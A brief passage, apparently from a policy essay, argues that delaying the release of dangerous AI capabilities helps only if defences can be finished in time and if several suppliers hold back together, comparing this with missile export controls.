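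The value of a delay also depends on how long the defence takes. Maintainers can often repair software in days or weeks, so a five-month delay can protect many users. Amodei warned that defending against an engineered virus could take years. In that case, five months would achieve little by itself, and several suppliers would have to hold the capability back together for much longer to give defenders time to finish.

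No single supplier can currently cause such a delay. Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview from the public indefinitely, but it could not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3. The missile controls lasted longer because fewer countries could make missiles, most major exporters joined, and countries left out could not download a substitute.
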